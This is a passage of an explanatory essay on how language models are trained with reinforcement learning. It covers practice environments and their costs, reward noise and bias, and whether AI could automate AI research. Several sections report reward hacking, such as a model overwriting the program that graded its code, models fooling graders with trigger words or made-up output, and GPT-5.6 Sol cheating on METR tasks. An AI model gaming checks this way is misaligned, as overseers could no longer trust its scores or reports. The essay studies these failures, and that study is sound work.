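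Models have since become very good at answering science questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Guessing would score about 25%. greghb was probably too pessimistic about whether a language model could learn textbook physics.

The score does not show where the knowledge came from. Developers now train models with demonstrations and RL as well as text, and the training data could have included some of the questions or very similar ones. The writer of each question also already knew the answer. A physicist with a strange reading has to work out whether the instrument is faulty and what to measure next, without a list of options to choose from. According to The Decoder, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models are good at deduction and induction but fail when they have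 to invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. Ho says that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only about 30% of the time in complex bioinformatics analyses. Sol is older than Astra, and Ho sells data meant to close this gap, but the difference between 30% and 96% is large enough to suggest that answering questions about a science is much easier than doing it.

### Recording skilled work

Karnofsky replied to greghb that developers could collect data missing from existing text. They could record researchers, contractors and volunteers at work, or design products to gather data as people use them. He thought this approach suited science and engineering especially well because so much of that work leaves a digital record.

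Some companies now do both. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that data suppliers spend huge sums on companies' private code repositories. The repositories show the code before and after engineers fixed a bug, so a supplier can give a model the broken version and check whether it can fix it. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn its users' data into training tasks. They also expect that partnerships between AI developers and software companies, such as Anthropic's with the biology software company Benchling, often involve building environments or tasks together.

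Some companies, however, don't want to help. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to use private messages on a large scale, because of legal problems and because rival companies hold the messages.

Recording also captures rare events slowly. If a company records 100 engineers for a year, it gets about 25,000 days of work. If each engineer deals with one serious failure a year, the recordings include only 100 examples of how to handle one, and the failures may have little in common. A developer who wants a model to handle failures well may have to stage them.

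### Building a practice environment

Barber and Denain describe an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. A task adds an instruction and a grader, which scores the attempt. In one of their examples, a model working in a copy of Excel has to turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region.

1. Choose the task and write the instruction. Someone who does this work for a living checks that the request is realistic and has only one sensible interpretation.
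2. Provide the tools. Programmers build a working copy of the spreadsheet program and decide whether the model will click on a screen or send commands directly.
3. Set the starting state. This is a file of sales records, perhaps with some duplicate rows and a misspelt region. Every attempt starts from an identical copy, so that differences in score reflect what the model did.
4. Write the grader. A program compares the finished table with a reference solution, and has to accept correct tables that look slightly different.
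5. Test the grader and the task. An expert who hasn't seen the solution tries the task, which shows whether it is possible. The builders also look for ways to score well without doing the work, and then run a model on the task many times to find out how hard it is.

Some tasks have no reference solution. For example, to train a model to make good slide presentations, a supplier may hire management consultants and designers to write a scoring guide or grade sample slides, according to ChinaTalk.

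Difficulty matters because a model learns nothing from attempts that all get the same score. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) of at least one success in 64 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 128. Once a model passes a task around 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one. Tasks therefore become less useful as models improve, and suppliers have to keep making new ones.

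### Cost and supply

A copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, and OpenAI has bought hundreds to develop its ChatGPT Agent. That would come to several million dollars. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000, although a few complicated software tasks have cost $20,000. A developer that wants exclusive rights pays four or five times as much.

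Training a model on a task can cost more than buying the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per training run. If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize builds environments, so it benefits if developers believe that cheap ones waste money. Still, on Mechanize's figures, a faulty $200 task could waste twelve times its price in computation.

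Estimates of total spending vary widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investment firm's analysis, put Anthropic's actual spending in the tens of millions of dollars a year and expected laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this figure includes other kinds of data. All these sums are small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computation for research and development in 2026.

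So money does not seem to be the main constraint. A billion dollars would buy half a million tasks even at $2,000 each. Barber and Denain's interviewees had more trouble maintaining quality as they made more tasks. They could find experts, but managing them and checking their work was hard, partly because a contractor may secretly have a language model do the work. One laboratory researcher complained that many copied websites were so buggy that they were useless.

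The number of environments that developers need depends on how far practice in one kind of work improves performance in another. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data, says that more than half of the company's training work now involves RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. The manager also says that there is proof of some generalisation but that it has "fundamental limitations". Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, goes further and argues, with only about 40% confidence, that recent models are becoming specialists, improving at programming while stagnating at simple logic. If he is right, developers need environments for nearly every part of an important task. Ho expects developers to have to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years,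 which would greatly benefit his new business.

### Generating environments automatically

Developers could get around the shortage of good builders if AI systems could build environments themselves. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 environments that language models generated. Each one runs on a database, so a grader can check whether, for example, the model cancelled the right order. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that training in these environments improved results on tests of tool use, including some unlike the training tasks. When the researchers inspected the environments, 44% of the bugs they found came from unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, and another 14% from operations that broke the database's rules. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes a larger collection, with 43,300 tasks in 4,326 simulated business settings.

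Synthetic problems can compete with real ones for training models to program. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared a small Llama model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments with one trained on 25,000 real programming contest problems. The model trained on synthetic problems did better at mathematics, which neither model had practised, and was more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten tries. But the synthetic problems came from a wider range of exercises, so the gain may be due more to variety than to how the problems were made.

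Variety seems to matter. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* concludes that performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of environments, so going from 500 to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. It also concludes that even these gains soon run out if the environments are too similar. The likely reason, according to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), is that a model can learn the surface patterns of similar environments instead of a general skill. A developer can get variety without using many tasks. One training run in *AgentMercury* used only 7.4% of the tasks but drew them from 53.5% of the settings.

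Variety is harder to define. An online booking system for a hotel and one for a dentist look different, but a model may need the same few steps for both. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) argues that most existing methods measure such surface differences and may miss whether the model is practising different abilities. The complexity of the environment may also matter. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) cites an argument by Andrews and colleagues that simple tasks in complex environments may teach more than complex tasks in simple ones. Developers who can only build simple environments may still find them useful, since *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that skills learned in simpler text-based environments carried over to more complex ones.

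Karnofsky suggested that competition between AI systems could also make practice challenging. He thought most of what was interesting and difficult in the human environment came from competition with other humans, so competing AI systems might not need a world that was accurate in every detail. He expected this approach to take a lot of computing power. In a simulated market, unlike in StarCraft, the designers also have to decide how customers behave, and the winner may be the system that best fits their assumptions.

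The same problem limits the automatic generation of practice environments. A language model can write a realistic ordering system because people invented the rules and wrote them down, but it has no such rules for how a drug company's untested compounds will behave.

### Four kinds of work compared

The table compares four kinds of work. The durations are rough and describe typical attempts.

| Work | What people record | What developers can simulate | How long one trial takes |
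|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Code, bug reports and tests, mostly in private repositories; few of the wrong turns | Nearly everything, because the real tools can run inside the environment | Seconds to hours |
| Computer use | Finished documents and database entries; fewer recordings of each click and the reason for it | Websites and office programs, if the copies are good enough | Minutes to hours |
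| Laboratory biology | Papers, genetic sequences and images; few failed experiments or details of technique | Data analysis and planning; living cells and whole bodies only poorly | Hours to weeks for an experiment, years for a treatment |
| Company management | Accounts, emails and minutes, nearly all private; few honest explanations of decisions | Bookkeeping and simple markets; staff, customers and competitors only poorly | Months to years |

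Suppose a training run makes 640,000 attempts, 64 at each of 10,000 tasks, and runs 1,000 at a time. If each attempt takes ten minutes, as a modest software task might, the run takes about four and a half days. If each attempt is a three-day experiment with growing cells, the run takes more than five years. If each attempt involves running a company for a year, the run takes 640 years, and the developer has to find 1,000 companies willing to be run by a model that is still in training.

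Developers can reduce these numbers by relying more on recordings. Ho, for example, is assembling data on everyday laboratory work, such as researchers sending a model photographs of their experiments to assess. Developers can also turn a past experiment into a task, much as they do with a past bug fix, by having the model predict a result they already know. But if the model proposes a different experiment, the record can't show what would have happened, and someone has to run the experiment in the laboratory. In programming, a different bug fix can be tested within minutes. In business, nobody will ever know how a merger that a chief executive turned down ten years ago would have turned out.

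## Reward signals: density, noise and bias

RL can teach a model only through the score it gets in a practice environment. Three properties of that score matter most. Density is how often feedback comes and how much information each piece contains. Noise is random error, as when a tired examiner marks some good essays down and some poor ones up. Bias is error that favours the wrong behaviour, as when an examiner gives long essays more credit than they deserve. Sparse or noisy scores make training slower and more expensive, but a developer can often compensate with more attempts. More attempts do not reduce bias, because a model scored by an examiner who favours long essays just gets more practice at writing them.

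### One training step

When a computer can check the work, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program decides whether each attempt succeeded. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, made the method popular. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide a training step into four stages:

1. Sample. The model makes several separate attempts at the same task, say eight. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
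2. Score. The checker gives each attempt a 1 or a 0.
3. Compare. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
4. Adjust. Gradient descent changes the parameters so that attempts with positive advantages become more likely and attempts with negative ones become less likely.

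A success has a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, and each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If seven succeed, each success has an advantage of only about +0.38, and the single failure has one of about −2.65.

If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a success rate p and n attempts, the chance that a group includes both successes and failures is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

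| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group, 8 attempts | Chance of a mixed group, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

Rad and colleagues derive that, when the checker makes no mistakes, a model improves at a task at a speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, where p is its success rate. The speed is highest when p is 50%. By that formula, a model that solves a task 1% of the time improves about 127 times more slowly than one that solves it half the time. At 0% it never improves, because there is no success to reinforce. They conclude that this kind of training sharpens abilities a model already has but can't reliably add new ones. However, their analysis treats each task separately. A model that practises easier tasks may start to solve a harder one occasionally, and can then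 learn from that one too.

### How much one score can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information a model gets from RL and from pretraining, measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He estimated that for most of pretraining, each token of text gives the model about 3 bits that it could not have predicted. A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit for a whole attempt. Early reasoning models used more than 10,000 tokens on a hard mathematics problem, so RL supplied less than 0.0001 bits per token. On software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, an attempt may run to a million tokens, which lowers the limit to a millionth of a bit per token. A score gives a full bit only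 when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, failure is expected, so an attempt gives about 0.08 bits on average.

These are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Much pretraining text is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. RL has also produced large gains from fairly little computation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, used 100,000 processor-hours of RL, which was 3.75% of its pretraining computation according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

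Ord suspects that RL teaches narrow skills in great depth, while a model's breadth comes from pretraining. DeepMind's early systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If Ord is right, developers need a usable reward for nearly every skill an important task involves.

Developers can make rewards denser by giving partial credit, such as the share of tests that a program passes, or by training a second model to score each step of the reasoning. But the extra scores contain errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grading errors in RL. In one study, researchers trained a model against a step-by-step grader and found that 43% of its apparent improvement disappeared when they rephrased its answers, because the grader had been rewarding style as well as logic.

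### What more RL computation buys

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 processor-hours to study how performance grows with RL computation, mostly in a model with 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics. Their results fit an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the success rate after an amount of computation C, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. M is the amount of computation needed to achieve half of the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, for example, 9 times M achieves 90% of the possible gain and 99 times M achieves 99%. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one run closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours.

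The ceiling depends on the model, data set and training method, so a developer can sometimes raise it. When the researchers used more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL computation, according to the summary of the work in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The ceiling may also be partly a product of the formula. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to its own training runs, one with a ceiling and one that rises by the same amount each time computation is multiplied by a given factor. Both fitted the results well. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so results must eventually fall below the second curve, but the data did not show where.

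Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* is pessimistic about the returns to RL. It uses OpenAI's published results to compare more RL with letting a finished model think for longer. To match the gain from 100 times as much thinking, a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much RL. Ord argues that such increases were affordable only because RL started from a very low base. DeepSeek's RL, for example, used 3.75% as much computation as pretraining, so it could grow about 27-fold before the two were equal. Growth beyond that would noticeably increase the total cost of training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Both points are fair, since Ord's ratio comes from a few models made by one company and better methods would change it.

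### Noise

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a small change has raised a model's success rate from 50% to 52%. The developer needs about 4,800 attempts with each version before a difference of two percentage points stands out from chance at the usual 95% level. Now suppose the grader gives the wrong score at random in a share e of cases. The measured difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, but the scores vary about as much as before, so the number of attempts has to grow by a factor of

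1 / (1 − 2e)²

At 20% error, the two versions appear to succeed 50% and 51.2% of the time, and the developer needs about 13,300 attempts with each to tell them apart. At 40% error, they appear to succeed 50% and 50.4% of the time, and the developer needs about 120,000 attempts with each. At 50% error, no number of attempts is enough. This is only an illustration, since training makes many small adjustments without testing each one this way.

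Rad and colleagues analysed the training process itself. They call the share of wrong attempts that a grader accepts the false-positive rate, and the share of correct attempts that it rejects the false-negative rate. Everything then depends on

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a J of 0. If J is above zero and the errors are random, the model eventually does as well as it would have with a perfect grader, but training takes longer, with about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. If J is below zero, training makes the model worse. When both error rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e. This factor is not squared here because the analysis follows the average adjustment and ignores random variation between sets of attempts.

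Experiments partly support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short Python exercises. With correct rewards, its score on other exercises rose from 0.487 to 0.890. They then repeated the training with errors, reversing all the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts. Reversing 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, though the uncertainty allowed for a loss of nearly three. Reversing 30% lowered it by about two points, and reversing 40% or more lowered it substantially.

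Grading errors on individual attempts did more harm. Reversing the results of 10% of attempts, instead of whole groups, lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. This may be because each attempt is scored relative to the others in its group. If all eight attempts in a group fail and the grader accepts one by mistake, that failure gets an advantage of +2.65 and training strongly reinforces it. This happens most often with difficult tasks. For a task that a model solves 1% of the time, a grader with 5% random error in each direction would be wrong about five of every six attempts it accepted. Any given correct attempt would still be far more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one, so training could succeed eventually, but early on it would mostly reinforce mistakes.

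Other models and training methods were less tolerant of noise. In experiments Gupta and Joshi review, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family rose from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test after training in which 40% of the questions had reversed rewards. With correct rewards it reached 76%. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. In another set-up with a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. More attempts can make up for noise only if the developer can afford them and the training stays stable for long enough.

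### When random rewards seem to work

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The Llama and OLMo2 model families improved little or got worse.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the improvement to test problems in the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the Qwen model reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, while a Llama model did so in 3.8%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation because the data sets it used are not listed among Qwen2.5-Math's training sources. It argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

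*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The reward was useless in both cases, so the useful information must have come from the instruction, which brought out behaviour the model already had. For every method in this area, a rising score may therefore mean that the reward taught the model something, or that almost any further training would have revealed the same ability. To tell the difference, researchers need a comparison run with random rewards and a test that is newer than the model.

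### Bias and reward hacking

Suppose one version of a model solves 52% of its tasks, and another solves 50% but words a tenth of its failures so that the grader wrongly accepts them. The second version scores 55%. A developer who compares the two on a hundred attempts might still choose the better version by luck, but with a million attempts will almost certainly choose the worse one.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding flaws to a perfect grader. They trained small models on sums with decimal numbers, which a program can always solve correctly. With the perfect grader, a model's success rate reached 85.6%. When the grader also accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the rate levelled off at 64.3%. The model still did the arithmetic, but it also began its responses with "Certainly", so almost every attempt soon passed.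 Learning stopped because the groups no longer contained both passes and failures.

When the trigger word was "python", the success rate ended at 0.6%. The model learned to write what looked like Python code and make up its output, and training reinforced this habit, which replaced the arithmetic. This can happen even if very few responses contain the word at the start, so a low error rate before training is little reassurance. The damage depends on whether the model can find the flaw and how much reward it gains by using it. A flaw that accepted the trigger only half the time did no such damage, because using it brought too little reward.

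Wrongly rejecting good work was much less harmful. When the grader rejected correct answers written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. Training took longer but ended with similar results.

Naturally occurring flaws also do harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a data set that earlier researchers had used as evidence that models could learn from entirely wrong answers. At least 16% of the "wrong" answers were correct. After removing these, Zhu and Kang trained a model on 12,769 problems with only wrong answers. It scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower on mathematics tests than a model they had trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. The same model had produced the wrong answers before training, so the rewards tended to reinforce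 mistakes it was already likely to make.

Reward hacking occurs when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. The model does not need to intend this, because training reinforces whatever earned the reward. The opportunity is greatest when the model can access the grader. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of attempts, and its true success rate was 1.2%. When the researchers reduced the advantage of attempts in which the network's internal activity resembled shortcut-taking, hacking fell to 24.9% of attempts and the true success rate rose to 12%.

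Developers can also repair the grader. One group hardened the graders for tasks involving software tools, which cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing honest success. Another group retrained a language model that graded answers so that it no longer accepted known trick phrases. This prevented every collapse they had seen, but a new search found phrases that it still accepted up to 31% of the time. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the perfect grader had to score every second step to prevent the collapse, and occasional use was not enough.

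Most of this evidence comes from small models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. The survey found no study of how grading errors affect training on long tasks that involve tool use, though important tasks will probably resemble these more than arithmetic problems. Larger models could be better at finding flaws in a grader, but their developers can also afford better graders, so it is unclear whether the problem gets worse with scale.

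### Sources of reward and their errors

Gupta and Joshi collect measurements of several kinds of grader. The last column of the table is J, calculated from their figures.

| Grader and material | Correct work rejected | Wrong work accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, mathematics answers | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model, mathematics answers | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Learned reward model, mathematics answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
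| Weak language model with a medical rubric | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 |
| Weak language model with a science rubric | 4.4% | 19.8% | 0.76 |

The studies used different test material, so the table can't be used to rank the graders. J is well above zero in every row, so if the errors were random, training with any of these graders should work. But J does not measure whether a model can learn to cause the errors.

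Automatic checks are inexpensive and consistent, and their errors depend on what they test. Programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because they may not recognise, for example, that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal. They reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. A developer can have a small language model recheck the rejected answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) used these rechecks to estimate the error rate and correct the training for it, but this correction added only 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points under realistic conditions.

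Unit tests usually have the opposite fault and accept some incorrect programs, because no set of tests covers every case. Measured success rates on HumanEval, a collection of programming exercises, fell by up to 29% when researchers used 80 times as many tests. Even a program that checks formal proofs can confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement correctly translates the original problem. In one system that automated the translation, about 15% of the answers that passed were wrong.

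A check can also be accurate but incomplete. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek added example conversations before RL, a reward for keeping to one language, and later a second stage of RL for helpfulness and harmlessness.

People can rate such qualities, as well as work that no program can check, but they are slow and make mistakes even on technical questions. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset of ordinary questions that people had translated into database queries. They found and corrected errors in 372 (62%). Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. For programming, Cotra suggested combining automatic tests with other signals, such as reviewers' ratings and the changes that a human collaborator makes. This helps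 if the signals have different flaws, since code that only looks tidy may please a reviewer but fail the tests.

A reward model trained on human ratings can score millions of attempts, but those ratings cover only some kinds of work. As the model in training changes, its attempts become less like the rated examples, so the reward model's scores can become less reliable. For example, when researchers used a step-by-step grader as the only reward, a small model's success rate on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% while its reward kept rising. The same researchers avoided this by using the grader only when every attempt in a group had failed. Pass-or-fail scores provide no training signal in those groups, so a flawed grader is more useful there and has less chance to mislead the model.

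A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and a language model usually checks answers against it. Rubrics extend RL to medicine, law and other fields where good answers may differ widely. Gupta and Joshi separate mistakes in applying the rubric from mistakes in the rubric itself. In a study of medical answers, the share of newly credited items that did not deserve credit rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader. A stronger grader prevented this rise. But even a strong grader can't reward qualities that the rubric leaves out, and when other language models compared answers without the rubric, they still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of the questions.

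Researchers found that some language models that grade without a rubric would accept an answer consisting only of a colon. During one training run with such a grader, 94% of the answers from the model being trained came to contain only the words "Thought Process:".

Developers can also train a model without an outside grader by treating its most common answer as correct. In one experiment, only 37% of those answers were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because even when the most common answer was wrong, most wrong attempts didn't match it and earned nothing. This training raised a Qwen model's score on a small set of competition problems from 12.9% to 40.2%. In longer runs on larger collections of problems, training with rewards of this kind eventually collapsed, because the model became more confident in its mistakes and nothing else corrected them. When researchers added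 a formal proof check to the most common answer, training worked about as well as with a full answer key.

Real-world results avoid many of these problems. For example, persuasive wording can't change whether a patient recovered. Results can still be a biased measure of what the developer wants, since sales may rise because an advertisement is misleading. Their main weakness is noise, such as the effect of luck on a drug company's results. Even without such luck, telling a 50% success rate from 52% takes about 4,800 attempts with each version, which is far more than the number of large drug companies in the world. The delay before each result further limits how many attempts are possible.

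### Mathematics and software

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. His "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, lists Wei's five conditions for easy verification: an objective right answer, a check that takes seconds, the ability to check many answers at once, low noise, and a score that ranks good answers instead of only passing or failing them. Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance.

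This is a rule of thumb, but progress in software seems to follow it. Redwood Research estimated in 2026 that AI systems' time horizons were around 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's tests. Part of this difference comes from training and part from the model's ability to check its own work as it goes. The experiments on bias suggest that Wei's conditions need a qualification. Low noise at the start of training is not enough, because a score can match quality closely on ordinary attempts but stop doing so once the model learns to exploit a flaw in the scoring.

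Mathematics probably comes closest to allowing easy, exact checking. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and then solved the only problem in it that no AI had solved before.

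The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the problem set changed, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from RL with checkable answers. Still, Wei's rule would lead one to expect progress this fast. Grading was difficult even here. The corrections Epoch AI published in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. An answer key also can't confirm that the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound or help decide which problems are worth solving.

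Software has proved harder to check than expected. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that software developers screened before its release. Each problem has tests that decide whether a model has solved it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, even if every other problem was sound. OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro, a newer set, is broken.

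The tests also accept some wrong solutions. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker searched for program changes that were known to be incorrect but passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it sampled. A developer who trained a model on problems like these would penalize some correct solutions and reward some wrong ones. Repairs can be cheap. One automated procedure fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for a total of $3.60. But the developer first has to notice the flaw, and better models may find flaws that weaker ones missed.

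METR had a related difficulty measuring the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some of the tasks. METR's estimate from the same set of attempts ranges from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scores the cheating. People can examine a few hundred test attempts and debate which ones should count, but a training run may include hundreds of thousands, so an automatic grader has to score them. If it rewards cheating, the model will learn to cheat.

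## AI research as the leading candidate task

AI research is partly programming, where feedback comes quickly and a computer can do much of the checking. The rest is deciding what to try and what the results mean, which is much harder to score. To meet the bar Cotra set in 2022, AI systems would have to do enough AI research to make AI progress many times faster. Whether developers can train them for that depends on which parts of the research hold progress back, and on whether very fast programming can make up for mediocre decisions.

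### Cotra's case for short training

Cotra argued in 2022 that AI research was unusually easy to automate with short training tasks. Developers could train on public code, companies' private repositories, recordings of engineers' keystrokes, and exercises generated by slightly smaller coding models. The trained model could then search for improvements partly by brute force, trying many small changes to architectures, optimisation algorithms, and loss functions (which measure a network's errors during training). Coding models already helped a little with some parts of a researcher's job, and she expected later ones to gradually take over increasingly complex parts.

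One commenter agreed that such a search would find some improvements but expected the easy ones to run out. The commenter asked for evidence that small changes could make training at least ten times cheaper, so that developers could move on to tasks with longer horizons. By Cotra's 2020 estimates, moving from her short-horizon class to her medium-horizon class multiplies the cost of training by about 3,000. Offsetting that increase would take about 800 changes that each cut the cost by 1%.

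Savings have added up to something close to that in at least one case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. But this took seven years, from 2019 to 2026, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so some of the methods that helped may not work as well in large models.

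### Whether labour or computing power sets the pace

Another commenter objected that Cotra's argument assumes human labour is by far the main limit on AI research. Cotra had cited surprisingly fast progress on several benchmarks. The commenter replied that most of the surprise came from two of them: MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The commenter added that the best scores on both came from fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques and a huge amount of computation, which AI systems doing the research would have needed too.

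Spending patterns give this objection some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. They also cite an estimate by You (2025) that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

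If a company spends its research budget efficiently, a 1% increase in one input raises total research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. If labour's share stays at a third, ten times as much labour raises research effort by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. A tenfold increase in effort would take a thousand times as much labour.

The share might change. The gain will be smaller than this if extra researchers can do little without extra experiments, and larger if they can replace experiments with careful thought. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to find out which is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive.

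Labour can also increase the number of experiments, since a team that makes its code twice as fast can run twice as many on the same processors. The commenter accepted that the supply of labour limits this kind of work, which includes designing hardware and writing the algorithms that spread training over many machines. But they thought training a model to do it would be harder, because it is a small speciality and companies keep much of the relevant material private.

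### Six kinds of work

Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, observes in his newsletter *Import AI 455* that much of AI researchers' work consists of tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments. Current systems can work independently for about that long. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* objects that a big research project also contains much "dark matter" that doesn't fit into any category of task. It predicts that, for now, AI will speed up research by working with people and shortening their wait for feedback, rather than by taking over whole projects.

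Suppose a researcher suspects that a model could skip some of its attention comparisons on long texts without losing accuracy. She has to decide whether the idea is worth her time, write code for it, and make the code fast enough to be useful. She then tests it on small models and checks whether the result means what it appears to. If all goes well, she asks to include it in a training run that costs millions of dollars.

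A computer can check much of the code by comparing its output with that of a slow, simple version that the researcher knows is correct. It can also time the new version. The small experiment produces a number too, but training results vary by chance, so she may have to repeat it many times before trusting a small improvement.

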